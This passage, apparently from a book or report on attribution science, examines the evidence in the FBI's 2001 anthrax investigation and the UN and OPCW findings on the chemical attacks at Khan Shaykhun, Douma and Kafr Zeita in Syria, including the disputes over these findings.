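The FBI also needed a reference collection of known samples to compare with the anthrax in the letters. From February 2002 it ordered American laboratories to send two samples of every Ames stock they held, and it asked foreign laboratories to do the same. It collected 1,070 samples, and the contractors screened 1,059 of them. Only eight tested positive for all four mutations. Seven came from USAMRIID and the eighth from a laboratory that had recently received material from there. Investigators used records to trace all eight to one flask, known as RMR-1029.

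That flask was unusual because the way its contents were produced gave mutants many chances to accumulate. Microbiologists normally start a new stock from a single colony, which keeps it genetically uniform. The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011), an independent assessment that the FBI had requested, explains that RMR-1029 pooled more than 30 batches from two Army sites, and that most of the material had not come from single colonies.

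### From a flask to a suspect

RMR-1029 belonged to Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had worked on anthrax at USAMRIID since 1980. The Department of Justice called the flask the source of "the murder weapon", but the spores in the letters had not come directly from it. Someone had grown them afterwards, in at least two batches, and could have started with an amount too small for anyone to miss.

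The shared source therefore left the FBI with a long list of people to investigate. Since 1997, up to 377 people had been able to enter the secure laboratories in the two USAMRIID buildings where material from the flask had been, though some may have been counted twice. Ivins had also sent some of the material to a commercial laboratory in the Midwest, where 42 more people had access. Genetic evidence could not distinguish between these people, so the FBI went back to alibis, work records and interviews.

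Ivins had spent about 31 hours alone in the laboratory on evenings and weekends in September 2001, compared with less than nine from January to July. He said he went there to escape a difficult home life. He had no alibi for either mailing. The anthrax vaccine programme on which he had built his career was in trouble before the attacks and recovered after them. The mailbox was near an office of a student sorority that he admitted being obsessed with, and he had a habit of driving long distances to post packages under false names.

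Some of this evidence is weaker than it first appears. Printing defects showed that the envelopes probably came from a post office in Maryland or Virginia, possibly the one in Frederick near Ivins's home. But other people could have bought them there too, since USAMRIID is in Frederick and Hatfill had a flat in the town. The FBI also ruled out many of Ivins's colleagues because they lacked the skill to prepare the anthrax or had not spent long enough alone in the laboratory. The National Research Council found no scientific basis for estimating how much skill or time the work required, and it could have taken anything from two or three days to several months.

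Other exclusions did not depend on such estimates. Of the 42 people at the Midwestern laboratory, 37 had worked full shifts on both days when someone could have posted the first letters, and Princeton was a 16-hour round trip by car. The case against Ivins was much stronger than the one against Hatfill, because Ivins had controlled the flask and could not explain his hours. It was still circumstantial, and no court tested it. Ivins killed himself in July 2008, while prosecutors were preparing to seek an indictment. The government closed the case in February 2010, concluding that he had acted alone.

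### What the review accepted and what it did not

The National Research Council's committee examined only the science and took no position on whether Ivins was guilty. It accepted that the FBI had identified the strain correctly, that nobody had genetically engineered the bacteria, and that building a reference collection was the right decision. It also found that the results supported an association between the letters and the flask. But it rejected the government's claim to have "conclusively identified" the flask as the parent of the spores, and held that science alone could not establish where they came from. Its chair, Alice Gast, called the evidence "consistent with their conclusions but not as definitive as stated", the Associated Press (2011) reported. The FBI replied that it had always relied on "the totality of the investigative process", according to Arab News.

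The main difficulty was that nobody could calculate how likely a coincidental match was. A contractor tried by setting aside 112 samples with unclear results and dividing the eight full matches by the remaining 947, which gave 0.84%. This treated the samples as independent draws from a larger population. They were not independent, because laboratories had been sharing the strain for twenty years, and a widely shared stock could appear many times in the collection while another appeared once.

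Seven of the eight matches came from USAMRIID, but this is less striking given that USAMRIID had supplied 598 of the 947 samples. If the eight matches had been scattered through the collection at random, there would have been about a one in seven chance that at least seven came from USAMRIID.

The committee also raised the possibility that the same mutations had arisen more than once, independently. Growing large quantities of spores can favour certain mutants, so two unrelated stocks might resemble each other. The FBI's advisers had recommended experiments to test this in 2007, but the FBI did not do them because it considered the experiments academic.

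GAO's *Anthrax* (2014), a review by the audit agency of the US Congress, later found a partial answer in the existing data. It identified 119 samples from laboratories that had received nothing, even indirectly, from USAMRIID since the flask was created. The D mutation appeared in 6.7% of them, about the same rate as in laboratories that had received material directly. D was therefore poor evidence of a link to the flask. It had also turned up in only one of the three letters the FBI tested for the mutations. The other three mutations appeared in none of the 119 samples, which is much better for the FBI's case, although the true rate of each could still be as high as about 2.5%.

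A chance match on all three mutations is extremely unlikely if they arise independently, because those small rates can then be multiplied together. It is less surprising if the same growing conditions favour all three. Without the experiments, nobody could say which was true.

### Matches the tests could miss

The tests were also less reliable than the early results had suggested. In 2007 the FBI had scientists take 30 samples from RMR-1029, following the instructions given to the laboratories. The tests detected all four mutations in only 16 of the 30 samples, and the A1 test missed its target 13 times. Another stock just like RMR-1029 could easily have gone unnoticed, particularly as the contractors tested only one of the two samples that each laboratory had sent.

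When GAO allowed for missed detections, it found 16 more samples with at least a 1% chance of having come from a stock with all four mutations. Fifteen were from the same two laboratories as the original eight, so these errors probably did not hide a rival source among the samples collected.

They mattered more for one piece of evidence against Ivins personally. In February 2002 he had sent the FBI a sample from the flask, which it rejected and threw away because he had used the wrong kind of tube. His replacement, sent in April, had none of the four mutations. The Department of Justice took this as a sign that he had deliberately sent something else. But a duplicate of his February sample had survived at a university in Arizona and tested positive for all four, so if he was trying to deceive the FBI, he had started only with the second sample.

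Six of the 30 test samples missed more than one of the four mutations, but none missed all four. The government had at first said that none missed more than one, and argued that a properly taken sample therefore could not miss all four. It later issued a correction. Because none of the 30 had missed all four, the National Research Council calculated that the chance of a genuine sample doing so was unlikely to be above 9.5%. For both copies of the April sample, that limit would fall to a little under 1% if the copies were independent, but they may well not have been, because Ivins had prepared them together.

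Another scientist's samples show that an innocent mistake could produce the same result. One of the eight samples that matched fully had a duplicate, taken from the same stock, that was negative on every test. The scientist who took it told GAO that he had not followed the instructions, although an FBI investigator had been in the room.

### How the collection fell short

Many of these problems came from how the FBI gathered its samples. It wrote the instructions for laboratories before anyone understood that rare mutants would matter. Laboratories had to take material from "multiple colonies", which could mean as few as two, and so small a selection could easily miss a rare mutant. The FBI never asked for new samples under better instructions.

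Most laboratories also chose and mailed their own samples. The National Research Council objected that FBI agents should have collected them, because whoever sent a sample might also have sent the letters. For much the same reason, an OPCW team investigating an alleged attack has the right to take its own samples.

The collection was also incomplete, although the government maintained that it had a sample of every Ames culture at every laboratory it had identified. One of the three foreign laboratories sent nothing. The FBI searched three American laboratories and took 308 samples, almost a third of the final collection. One of these laboratories had originally submitted three samples, and the search produced 68 more. Some of the 308 were duplicates of stocks the FBI already had, but GAO found that hundreds came from stocks the laboratories had not submitted.

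Late in its work, the committee also learned of samples from an overseas site where a terrorist group had allegedly run an anthrax programme. Tests for Ames DNA had given inconsistent results, and no live anthrax had grown from them. The committee had not seen the classified material and asked for a proper review of it. The Department of Justice maintained that it had found no link between al-Qaeda and the letters.

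### What a match is worth

A match is only as informative as the reference collection and the known rate of false matches allow. Suppose investigators compare a weapon with 1,000 stocks, one of which is the true source, using a test that wrongly matches 1% of unrelated stocks. They should expect about ten false matches alongside the real one, so any single match has about a one in eleven chance of being the source. If the false-match rate is one in a million, a match is close to conclusive. But if the true source is missing from the collection, every match is false, however accurate the test.

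The same rule applies to similar comparisons, including tests of which earlier model an AI system derives from. In the anthrax case, the FBI knew neither figure well. RMR-1029 is still by far the most likely source, because three of the mutations were absent from every unrelated sample and the complete set appeared only in material from the flask. But this is a judgement about the evidence as a whole, and nobody can justify giving it a numerical probability.

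Whole-genome sequencing, which became practical during the investigation, could compare far more mutations than the four the FBI used. The National Research Council thought it might strengthen or weaken the link to the flask, and urged the government to keep the samples.

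## Khan Shaykhun, 2017: a named perpetrator and a veto

On the morning of 4 April 2017, sarin killed about 100 people in Khan Shaykhun, a rebel-held town in north-western Syria. At least 200 more survived severe poisoning. The United States blamed the Syrian air force and, three days later, fired 59 cruise missiles at its Shayrat airbase, according to SIPRI. Syria denied using chemical weapons.

UN investigators confirmed that sarin was used in the 2013 Ghouta attack, but they had no authority to name the attacker. By 2017, a body with that authority existed.

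### Two bodies with separate jobs

The OPCW's director-general had set up the Fact-Finding Mission in 2014, on terms agreed with the Syrian government. The mission's mandate excluded attribution, so the Security Council unanimously created the Joint Investigative Mechanism in August 2015, after negotiations mainly between the United States and Russia. Its task was to identify, "to the greatest extent feasible", the people, groups or governments that had carried out, organised, sponsored or otherwise been involved in an attack. It could investigate only attacks that the Fact-Finding Mission had confirmed or thought likely.

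The new body was not a court and could not compel anyone to hand over evidence. Its three-member leadership panel graded evidence on a scale set out in the Joint Investigative Mechanism's *First report* (2016). "Overwhelming" evidence was highly convincing, "substantial" evidence was very solid, and "sufficient" evidence was credible and reliable enough to support a finding that a party was involved. The panel would also report when the evidence was insufficient. The boundaries between these grades are vague, but the panel could name a government on "sufficient" evidence alone.

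The panel left five of its first nine cases open without naming a perpetrator, according to the Joint Investigative Mechanism's *Fourth report* (2016). One was an attack on Kafr Zeita on 18 April 2014. Government aircraft had bombed the area that day, but someone had removed the remains of the suspected chemical weapon. Investigators could not tell whether the toxic chemicals had been in a bomb or in something on the ground that a bomb had hit. In three other cases, they found that government helicopters had dropped devices that released chlorine. They also held Islamic State responsible for shelling the town of Marea with mustard gas.

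The Joint Investigative Mechanism's *Seventh report* (2017) added two findings, bringing the total to four against the government and two against Islamic State. The second Islamic State case, at the village of Umm Hawsh in September 2016, was much easier to attribute than Khan Shaykhun. The mortar shells had a range of two kilometres at most, and only Islamic State and the Kurdish-led Syrian Democratic Forces were that close. The shells had most likely come from the east or south-east, where Islamic State was positioned.

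### What both sides accepted

An advance team from the Fact-Finding Mission left within 24 hours for a neighbouring country, where some casualties had gone for treatment. The team attended autopsies and collected samples from patients and the dead. It kept these samples in its custody throughout, and the OPCW (2017) called the results "incontrovertible evidence" of exposure to sarin or something very like it. Other people had collected the soil and other environmental samples from the town.

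The dispute was over how sarin got to Khan Shaykhun. The Syrian government supplied its own evidence and did not dispute that sarin had been there.

The Joint Investigative Mechanism started with eight possible explanations, including those proposed by governments, and concentrated on three. An aircraft might have dropped a chemical bomb, someone might have set off a device on the ground to frame the government, or an air strike might have hit a store of toxic chemicals. Investigators found little evidence for the third. The Syrian government's own samples from one bombed house contained no sarin. Another supposed weapons depot appeared to be a medical site where rescuers had treated the victims.

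### The crater and the metal in it

The sarin came from a crater in a road in the north of the town. A satellite image from 3 April showed no crater there, but a witness photographed and filmed one shortly after 8:00 the next morning. It was about 1.5 metres wide and nearly half a metre deep.

The Syrian government argued in a technical report that someone had set off a small device on the road and planted pieces of metal to make it look like an air strike. The investigators consulted three forensic and defence institutes and two explosives specialists, who worked from photographs and video. The specialists thought a ground explosion unlikely because it would have done far more damage nearby, and a metal cabinet three to five metres from the crater had no significant holes. One piece of metal was very deep in the crater, and there were no marks from digging tools. The evidence was more consistent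 with the impact of a heavy bomb carrying only a small explosive charge, although one institute could not rule out other causes.

The crater was therefore good evidence of an air attack, but it could not show whose aircraft had carried out the attack, because Russia and an American-led coalition were also flying missions over Syria.

The metal pieces from the crater might have narrowed this down. One appeared to be a filler cap from a chemical weapon, and the investigators had information from an unnamed source that its design matched only Syrian chemical bombs. But unidentified people later removed the pieces, and nobody recorded who held them afterwards. The investigators accepted that this weakened the evidence. The early photographs help a little, because they show the cap and the larger piece in the crater within three hours of the attack, which left little time to plant them.

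### The aircraft

Two witnesses filmed smoke over the town from different angles. Forensic analysts dated both videos to between 6:42 and 6:52 that morning, found no sign of manipulation, and heard an aircraft and an explosion in each. None of the four plumes of smoke came from the crater, however, so the videos show an air raid around the time of the sarin release but do not show the release itself. Several witnesses also reported seeing or hearing aircraft early that morning, though one said there were none until about 11:00.

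In April the Syrian government said publicly that its aircraft had bombed the town around noon with conventional weapons, but an air force representative later told the investigators that no Syrian aircraft had attacked the town that day.

Syria provided copies of handwritten logbooks from Shayrat at the investigators' request. Two entries matched the time of the attack, but they recorded conventional strikes on places about 8 and 18 kilometres from Khan Shaykhun. One of the pilots told investigators that he had flown no closer to the town than 7 to 9 kilometres. Syria reported the other pilot missing in action. In earlier cases, Syria had first told the investigators that no flight plans existed, then mentioned that a national committee had reviewed them. It never gave the investigators the committee's results.

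A map released by the United States showed an aircraft over the town at 6:37 and 6:46. The investigators saw another map that put the closest approach at about five kilometres. A weapons expert advised that a bomb dropped from any of these distances could have hit the town, depending on the aircraft's height, speed and course. The panel therefore found that a Syrian aircraft had been in the "immediate vicinity", but it had no specific information to confirm or rule out an attack by an aircraft from Shayrat.

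The evidence about the aircraft was the weakest part of the case. Edmond Mulet, the Guatemalan official who led the panel, acknowledged that he could not say with certainty which base the aircraft had left or what type it was, according to the record of the UN Security Council's *8090th meeting* (2017). The American missile strike on Shayrat had therefore relied on a claim that the investigation never fully confirmed. Kazakhstan's ambassador, who supported the panel's work, found the conclusions about the Syrian air force "not thoroughly convincing".

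### Patients admitted too early

The medical evidence confirmed that many people had inhaled or touched sarin, but it could not show who had released it. Critics of the investigation could also point to problems with the times in the hospital records. Of the 247 patients whose records the investigators received, 57 were recorded as admitted at 6:00, 6:20 or 6:40, which the investigators considered earlier than the attack. The records also showed ten patients at a hospital 125 kilometres away by 7:00.

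If those times were right, the sarin escaped before the air raid shown in the videos, which would seriously weaken the case against the air force. The investigators did not look into the discrepancies and said they could not tell whether staging or poor record-keeping in the chaos had caused them.

Poor record-keeping is much more likely than staging. To reach the distant hospital by 7:00, patients would have had to leave town at around 5:30, about an hour before the first reported warnings of an aircraft. The investigators could only place the attack between 6:30 and 7:00, so a recorded time of 6:40 was not necessarily too early. But they should have asked the hospitals about 57 suspicious records, especially since staging was central to the dispute.

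Another oddity was that one patient's urine tested positive for a breakdown product of sarin while the blood tested negative, which medical experts called impossible. The investigators thought cross-contamination during sampling was the most likely cause. Videos also showed rescuers performing chest compressions on a patient who was lying face down. The panel accepted that poor training or exaggeration for the media might explain such scenes. Neither would explain the sarin in samples that the Fact-Finding Mission itself had taken from victims.

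### Matching the sarin to Syria's stock

The strongest link to the government came from a chemical comparison, similar in principle to the FBI's comparison of anthrax samples. In 2014, before Syria's declared stockpile was destroyed, the OPCW kept samples of a sarin ingredient from it. Manufacturing leaves impurities in a chemical, and some of these can indicate where it came from. The Joint Investigative Mechanism had a laboratory compare five samples from the stockpile with samples from Khan Shaykhun.

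The laboratory found one marker in all five stockpile samples and in the samples from the town. It also found two other kinds of marker in the town samples and traced them to an impurity in two of the stockpile samples. The investigators concluded that the ingredient had very likely come from Syria's stock. Mulet said the combination of markers would be very hard to reproduce, even for someone who knew exactly what it was.

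The markers also helped with the problem of custody, because they appeared in samples from both non-governmental organisations and the Syrian government. Opponents of the government might have tampered with their own samples, but it is hard to see how they could have tampered with the government's. This does not rule out that somebody planted Syrian sarin at the site before anyone took samples.

The comparison used only five reference samples, all from Syria, whereas the FBI had collected about a thousand from many laboratories in the anthrax investigation. The investigators described the markers as "believed to be unique" on the basis of laboratory experiments. They had not surveyed other countries' stocks, so they had no measured rate of false matches. Such a survey would have been very difficult, since governments that had made sarin would have had little reason to hand over samples.

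A later investigation gave the match some support. Masterson (2020), in *OPCW Blames Syria for 2017 Attacks*, reported that the OPCW had linked sarin from an attack on the town of Ltamenah, five days before the one on Khan Shaykhun, to the same stock. A second match makes a coincidence less likely, but it does not show how often sarin from elsewhere would also match.

The investigators pointed out that even a perfect match would show only where the ingredient came from. Rebels could in theory have stolen it, but they would then have had to release the sarin around the time of an air raid, make a crater that experts would mistake for one left by a bomb, and bury metal deep inside it without any witness reporting it. The case as a whole is therefore much stronger than the flight evidence alone.

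The panel wrote that it was "confident" Syria was responsible and that it had "sufficient" evidence, its term for the lowest level of evidence that could support a finding. It did not name a unit, commander or pilot.

### Why nobody visited the town

Neither body sent investigators to Khan Shaykhun. Russia's representative told the Security Council that a court would find it absurd if investigators had not visited the scene of a crime. He also complained that nobody could be certain where the samples had come from.

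The Joint Investigative Mechanism replied that the area was under fire and controlled by the Nusra Front, a listed terrorist group. Someone had also filled the crater with concrete, and a visit could have endangered witnesses. Russia countered that UN security officials had already reached an agreement with the local armed groups. Mulet answered that the same officials had warned that such an agreement would not remove the danger.

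The division of labour made this problem worse. The Fact-Finding Mission was in the region within days, when a visit to the site would have been most useful. It decided not to go, partly because its only task was to confirm the use of chemical weapons, which Syria did not dispute. The crater mattered most for establishing who was responsible, but the body with that task received the case almost three months after the attack.

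Becker-Jakob argues that the OPCW made up for missing site visits by comparing information from different sources. The Joint Investigative Mechanism did the same and checked for circular reporting, in which apparently separate sources repeat one original claim. That check would have helped the American analysts in the yellow rain case.

Russia had a better point about Shayrat, where the investigators took no samples. They went there in October with three OPCW experts but reasoned that they had little chance of finding traces of a single bomb on a base of about ten square kilometres. Although a negative result would have meant little, the team was already there, and a positive result would have been very strong evidence.

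### Five vetoes in 2017

Russia helped create the Joint Investigative Mechanism but began to question the investigators' methods when they started to assign blame in 2016. In February 2017, Russia and China vetoed sanctions on those the investigators had named. In April, Russia vetoed a resolution condemning the Khan Shaykhun attack and stressing Syria's duty to provide information about its flights.

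The Joint Investigative Mechanism's mandate was due to expire in mid-November. On 24 October, two days before the Khan Shaykhun report came out, the United States put a one-year renewal to a vote. It wanted the Council to decide on the Mechanism's future before learning whom the report blamed. Russia objected that the report should come first, and said it would accept "clear, incontrovertible evidence of guilt". Eleven of the 15 members voted for renewal, but Russia vetoed it, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Renew Mandate of Joint Investigative Mechanism*.

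Waiting to read a report before extending the investigators' mandate gives a permanent member of the Security Council a chance to punish them if they accuse its ally. This risk exists even though it is reasonable to want to read the report first.

Russia rejected the finding when it came out. On 16 November it vetoed a second American draft. Its own draft, which criticised the investigators' methods, received only four votes. The next day Japan proposed a 30-day extension, and Russia vetoed that too, although 12 members supported it. Sweden and Uruguay circulated a last compromise, but Russia also opposed it, and the mandate ended. Security Council Report's *January 2018 Monthly Forecast* (2017) notes that some members doubted whether Russia had ever seriously wanted to keep the investigative body, because it had rushed its drafts forward without negotiating.

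### A mandate that one vote could end

The Joint Investigative Mechanism needed the Council's approval every year, so Syria's ally could stop the investigations by blocking the next renewal, without having to disprove a finding. The need for renewal had disrupted the work even before the vetoes. In late 2016, experienced staff left while the Council argued over an extension, and ambassadors later estimated that the mechanism lost about six months of working time.

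Without Russia's support, however, the Council could not have created the body or required Syria to cooperate with it. Syria's cooperation was incomplete, but it gave investigators the logbooks, an interview with a pilot and access to Shayrat.

If the mandate had had no expiry date, a veto could have kept the investigation going instead of ending it. The UN inspectors in Iraq in the 1990s had an open-ended mandate, so ending their work required a Council decision, which any permanent member could have blocked. Russia might never have accepted those terms for Syria. In 2018 the OPCW's members, none of which has a veto, voted to create a successor inside their own organisation.

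## Douma and Kafr Zeita: the OPCW names perpetrators

In June 2018, seven months after Russia's veto ended the Joint Investigative Mechanism, the members of the OPCW gave the organisation the task of naming perpetrators in Syria. The British proposal needed a two-thirds majority, according to *Ban on chemical weapons is reinforced by today's crucial vote* (2018). McLeish's *Chemical weapons* records that it passed by 82 votes to 24, with 26 abstentions. Russia, Syria, Iran, China, India and South Africa were among those that voted against it.

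### The argument over the mandate

Russia argued that only the Security Council may take coercive measures against a state, and that attributing blame is part of that power. Iran argued that the convention gives the OPCW's staff no right to attribute responsibility. Opponents said that members would have to amend the convention first. Any one state can block an amendment by voting against it.

Supporters thought the members already had the authority, because Article VIII of the convention requires them to oversee it, promote its purpose and review compliance. The decision also stayed close to the convention's language. It directed the OPCW to identify perpetrators by reporting "all information potentially relevant to the origin" of the weapons, and the convention already required investigators to report anything that might identify a weapon's origin.

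Iran had a point, because naming an air force goes well beyond noting an impurity in a sample. Russia's argument was weaker. Naming a culprit does not coerce anyone, and the decision left sanctions and force to the Security Council. UN specialists sent by the Secretary-General had also named Iraq in 1986.

Opponents next tried to block funding for the new work. In October 2018 the OPCW's Executive Council failed to approve a budget that included it. The budget received 27 votes, one short of two-thirds of the Council's 41 members. The full conference passed the budget in November, by 99 votes to 27, and rejected a Chinese and Russian proposal to send the plans to a working group. It also approved a special fund for computer systems. A few weeks earlier, the Dutch government had revealed that it had caught Russian military intelligence officers preparing to hack the OPCW's networks.

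The Investigation and Identification Team started work in June 2019. Like its predecessor, it is not a court, and it can investigate an attack only after the Fact-Finding Mission has found that the attack at least likely took place. It also cannot rule that a state has broken the convention.

The team has published five reports. The first (OPCW, 2020) attributed three attacks on Ltamenah in March 2017 to the Syrian air force, including one in which a chlorine cylinder was dropped on a hospital. The second, in April 2021, also found the air force responsible for a chlorine attack on Saraqib in February 2018. The fourth, in 2024, blamed Islamic State for an attack on Marea in 2015. The third and fifth covered Douma and Kafr Zeita.

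### Douma and the first finding

By April 2018 Douma was the last rebel-held town in eastern Ghouta, which government forces had besieged for five years. Surrender talks broke down on 6 April and air strikes resumed. On the evening of 7 April, people in Douma reported a gas attack on two buildings. The next morning, the rebel group holding the town agreed to surrender.

The United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian sites on 14 April. OPCW inspectors reached the first building a week later and the second on 25 April, with Russian military police providing security. They found a yellow industrial gas cylinder at each. One was on the roof of a three-storey apartment block where 43 people had died, and the other was in a bedroom of an empty apartment.

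The Fact-Finding Mission reported in March 2019 that it had reasonable grounds to believe a toxic chemical had been used as a weapon. It said the chemical was "likely" chlorine gas and the cylinders were a "possible" source. It found no nerve agent.

### The inspectors who disagreed

Two months later, a group of critics called the Working Group on Syria, Propaganda and Media published an internal OPCW engineering assessment of the cylinders. The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) dates the assessment to 27 February 2019, two days before the official report. The inspector who wrote it thought both cylinders were more likely placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft. If he was right, someone had staged the scene, as Syria and Russia maintained.

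WikiLeaks published six more documents in November and December. Four concerned the preparation of a July 2018 interim report, according to *Leaked OPCW documents*. In a statement circulated by the United Nations (2020), one dissenting inspector said that by then the team had "serious misgivings that a chemical attack had occurred".

The OPCW investigated the leaks and attributed them to two former officials, whom it called only Inspectors A and B. According to Arab News' *Russian denials of Syria chemical attack undermined by inquiry*, the inquiry found that Inspector A, who wrote the engineering assessment, had not seen all the interviews, laboratory results and expert studies. Inspector B had travelled to Damascus with the mission but never went to Douma, because he had not completed the required training. He left the OPCW in August 2018, before most of the work was done. Both men declined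 to take part in the inquiry.

These are good reasons to give less weight to the early doubts. Laboratories had tested only 29 of 129 samples when the interim report came out, according to *OPCW finds possible use of chlorine, no evidence of sarin, in Douma* (2018). But these reasons don't refute the engineering assessment, which dates from the last days of the investigation and could still be right about a dent in a cylinder even though the engineer's file was incomplete.

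The inquiry investigated breaches of confidentiality and did not try to settle that question. *OPCW Tries to Discredit Whistleblowers in Response to Douma Leaks* (2020), published on a site hostile to the Western strikes, correctly said that the inquiry ignored the substance of the leaks. The OPCW's director-general, Fernando Arias, nevertheless used the inquiry to dismiss the two men as people who "could not accept that their views were not backed by evidence". The Daily Herald reported that he called the inquiry independent and external, but according to the OPCW (2020), his own deputy led it, with help from two outside investigators.

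### Testing the claim that someone staged the scene

Four years after the Fact-Finding Mission's report on Douma, the OPCW's Investigation and Identification Team found reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter, flying from Dumayr airbase under the control of the Tiger Forces, had dropped both cylinders (OPCW, 2023). The same unit was later named in the Kafr Zeita case.

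A laboratory found a phenol compound with four chlorine atoms in concrete from the room directly under the rooftop cylinder. This was evidence against one version of the staging theory, in which someone had splashed household bleach around to imitate a chlorine attack. Chlorine gas disappears within hours, so chemists had to look for the compounds it leaves behind. In concrete, chlorine atoms attach one at a time to chemicals called phenols. Bleach can add up to three. The molecule is then so unreactive that adding a fourth takes chlorine gas, which is much more reactive than bleach.

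The team considered whether an old pesticide could have left the four-chlorine compound in the concrete. Some pesticides contain small amounts of it, but their main ingredient has five chlorine atoms, and the concrete contained none of that ingredient. Chemists know of no natural process that would remove the main ingredient and leave the impurity. The traces also weakened with distance. Concrete from across the street had only the one- and two-chlorine compounds, and a control sample from 20 metres away had no reportable amount of any of the compounds.

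This evidence has a weakness in its chain of custody. Someone other than the OPCW's inspectors collected the sample containing the four-chlorine compound the day after the attack, and an OPCW-designated laboratory received it in late July. The team says it reconstructed the custody record for those three and a half months. The inspectors' own sample from the edge of the crater contained only the three-chlorine compound, which bleach can also produce.

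A piece of wood from the basement is useful evidence because the inspectors collected it themselves. It came from a conifer and contained two chlorinated chemicals that, according to the team's expert, only chlorine gas would produce together. Chemists had not published this before the attack, so a forger could hardly have known to create both. Chlorine is also heavier than air, so it would collect in a basement.

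This chemical evidence doesn't show how the cylinder got onto the roof, because a full cylinder carried up the stairs and opened there would have left the same traces. A video taken an hour after the attack shows frost on the cylinder, which forms when liquefied gas escapes quickly. The frost suggests that the cylinder released its contents on that roof that evening, but frost would have formed whether or not the cylinder had fallen from a helicopter.

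To answer that question, the team brought in two specialists who had not worked on Douma before, one in terminal velocity and one in missile trajectories. Two outside institutions dropped cylinders in trials, and the team commissioned simulations of almost 80,000 trajectories. It concluded that the rooftop cylinder had fallen from the air, ruptured and released its gas rapidly into the building, and that the other had broken through a roof and leaked slowly.

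Syria and Russia also argued that a chemical attack would have been pointless for an army that was already winning. But people with inside knowledge of the surrender talks told the team that the attack's effect on civilians was a key reason the rebels surrendered.

### What the team answered and what it left open

The theory that bleach produced the chemical traces is no longer credible. The theory that someone placed the cylinders by hand is much weaker than it was in 2019, because new experts tested it with physical trials and still concluded that the cylinders were dropped from the air. It would also require the forgers to have released enough chlorine to kill 43 people in one building.

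Nobody can now repeat the examination. In 2018 Syria told the OPCW that it had moved the cylinders to a secure place for its own investigation. In July 2021 it reported that they had been destroyed, and it never shared the investigation's findings. If the dents had shown that someone placed the cylinders by hand, Syria could have invited independent engineers to confirm it during those three years.

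Syria also refused to let the team into the country and did not reply to a request for information in December 2021. Russia replied to a similar request, but only repeated that the 2018 decision was beyond the OPCW's legal powers (*ultra vires*).

The criticism of how the OPCW treated its own staff is still valid. The OPCW first responded to a technical disagreement with an inquiry into possible breaches of confidentiality, and did not respond with technical work until 2023. In its report that year, the team complained of "purported reports and assessments" that at times looked like disinformation, and some of the public campaign around Douma did fit that description. But the OPCW would have protected its finding better by promptly publishing a signed-off account of the engineers' disagreement, with both sides' calculations, than by ruling that the dissenters were not whistle-blowers.

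### Kafr Zeita: four explanations for one cylinder

The OPCW had visited the sites at Douma but could no longer examine the cylinders, while for Kafr Zeita it had the cylinder but its team never saw where it landed.

The team started with four possible explanations. In two, someone staged the attack, either by releasing a chemical and planting a used cylinder from an earlier attack, or by planting an empty commercial cylinder and having people pretend to be ill. In the other two, an aircraft dropped a chlorine weapon, or someone fired or released one from the ground.

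The cylinder's markings identified it as a chlorine container made in China in 2001. In October 2024, the OPCW took 12 samples of rust, paint and brass to find out whether gas had escaped from it, and from where. Rust on the neck contained about seven times as much chloride, a residue of chlorine, as rust on the body. A chemical that forms when chlorine reacts with paint was 21 times more concentrated at the base of the neck than about 60 centimetres further down. Both results are consistent with gas rushing out of a broken valve at the top.

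The ratios rest on few samples. The sevenfold figure compares two samples from the neck with two from the body, and the 21-fold figure depends on a single paint sample from near the neck. The chloride level also rose again at the bottom rim. The team attributed this to the cylinder tumbling down a slope after it broke, which would have disturbed the flow of gas. That explanation is reasonable, but the gradient is still clear only near the top.

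The brass valve was better evidence because it also showed roughly when it had been exposed to chlorine. A photograph taken about 15 hours after the attack shows the broken surface as red-brown. Chlorine gas causes this colour by stripping zinc out of brass and leaving copper behind. In laboratory tests it turned brass red-brown within half an hour, while bleach turned it black-green. The colour does not last, and on a similar cylinder from Saraqib a layer of corrosion had visibly formed within 14 days. The Kafr Zeita cylinder had therefore been exposed to chlorine only recently, and the team knew of no other cylinder attack nearby in the preceding days from which someone could have taken it.

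The second explanation, that the incident was staged with an empty cylinder and actors, also had to fit the medical evidence. The team identified 62 people with symptoms consistent with chlorine exposure, and had medical records and authenticated videos. Two toxicologists reviewed anonymised accounts from 28 people and found nothing that pointed to another substance. Five casualties with severe symptoms went into intensive care, and nobody died.

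### From the damage to a helicopter

An expert in impacts attributed the bulge in the cylinder's nose to hitting rocky ground at about 120 metres per second. Pushing it off the side of the valley, which is 20 to 30 metres high, could not have produced that speed, because a fall from 30 metres reaches only about 24 metres per second. The Fact-Finding Mission had found no trace of explosives on the metal.

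A launch from the ground was also implausible. The cylinder had no sign of a rocket motor, and firing it from a gun with its fins attached would have required a barrel at least five times as wide as those of modern field artillery.

That left an aircraft. A second expert simulated more than 40,000 drops, from heights of 100 to 2,200 metres and at speeds of 10 to 300 metres per second, and looked for those that would produce the right speed and angle of impact. Three kinds of flight fitted:

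- a helicopter moving very slowly, at more than 800 metres
- a helicopter near its top speed, at more than 550 metres
- an aeroplane flying unusually slowly, at no more than 150 metres

The aeroplane would have had to fly from north-west to south-east to approach the hillside at the correct angle, but no witness described that route. Twenty people said they had seen or heard a helicopter.

All 40,000 simulations depend on the first expert's estimate of the impact speed. An error in that estimate would affect every one of them, so they count as one piece of evidence. The team also had 53 witness statements, 29 of which the Fact-Finding Mission had taken earlier, and these are a useful independent check.

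At least 14 witnesses described a dark yellow cloud lit by the setting sun, but the team placed the attack between 19:00 and 19:40, and its own weather section gives sunset as 18:16. The team does not explain the discrepancy. Faulty memory is the most likely reason, because 18 witnesses supported the later time and the first alert on social media appeared at 19:17. But the team used its estimated time to search flight records, so an error of even half an hour could have affected that search.

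The weapon's design is stronger evidence against forgery. The cylinder was strapped into a metal cradle with three fins, which made it fall nose first. As far as the team knew, this was the first attack to use that design, which later appeared at Ltamenah, Saraqib and Douma and became standard for such weapons. A forger who wanted to frame the government in October 2016 would surely have copied a weapon it was already known to use. This does not rule out the possibility that the same forgers staged every attack, but they would have needed a way to smash cylinders into the ground each time as fast as if they had been dropped from an aircraft.

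### From a helicopter to an airbase

Only the Syrian and Russian air forces controlled the sky over Kafr Zeita, and both flew the Mi-8/17, the type of helicopter the team identified. The rebels had no crewed aircraft. The team found nothing to suggest that Russia had carried out the attack, and earlier investigations had traced several similar chlorine drops to Syrian helicopters.

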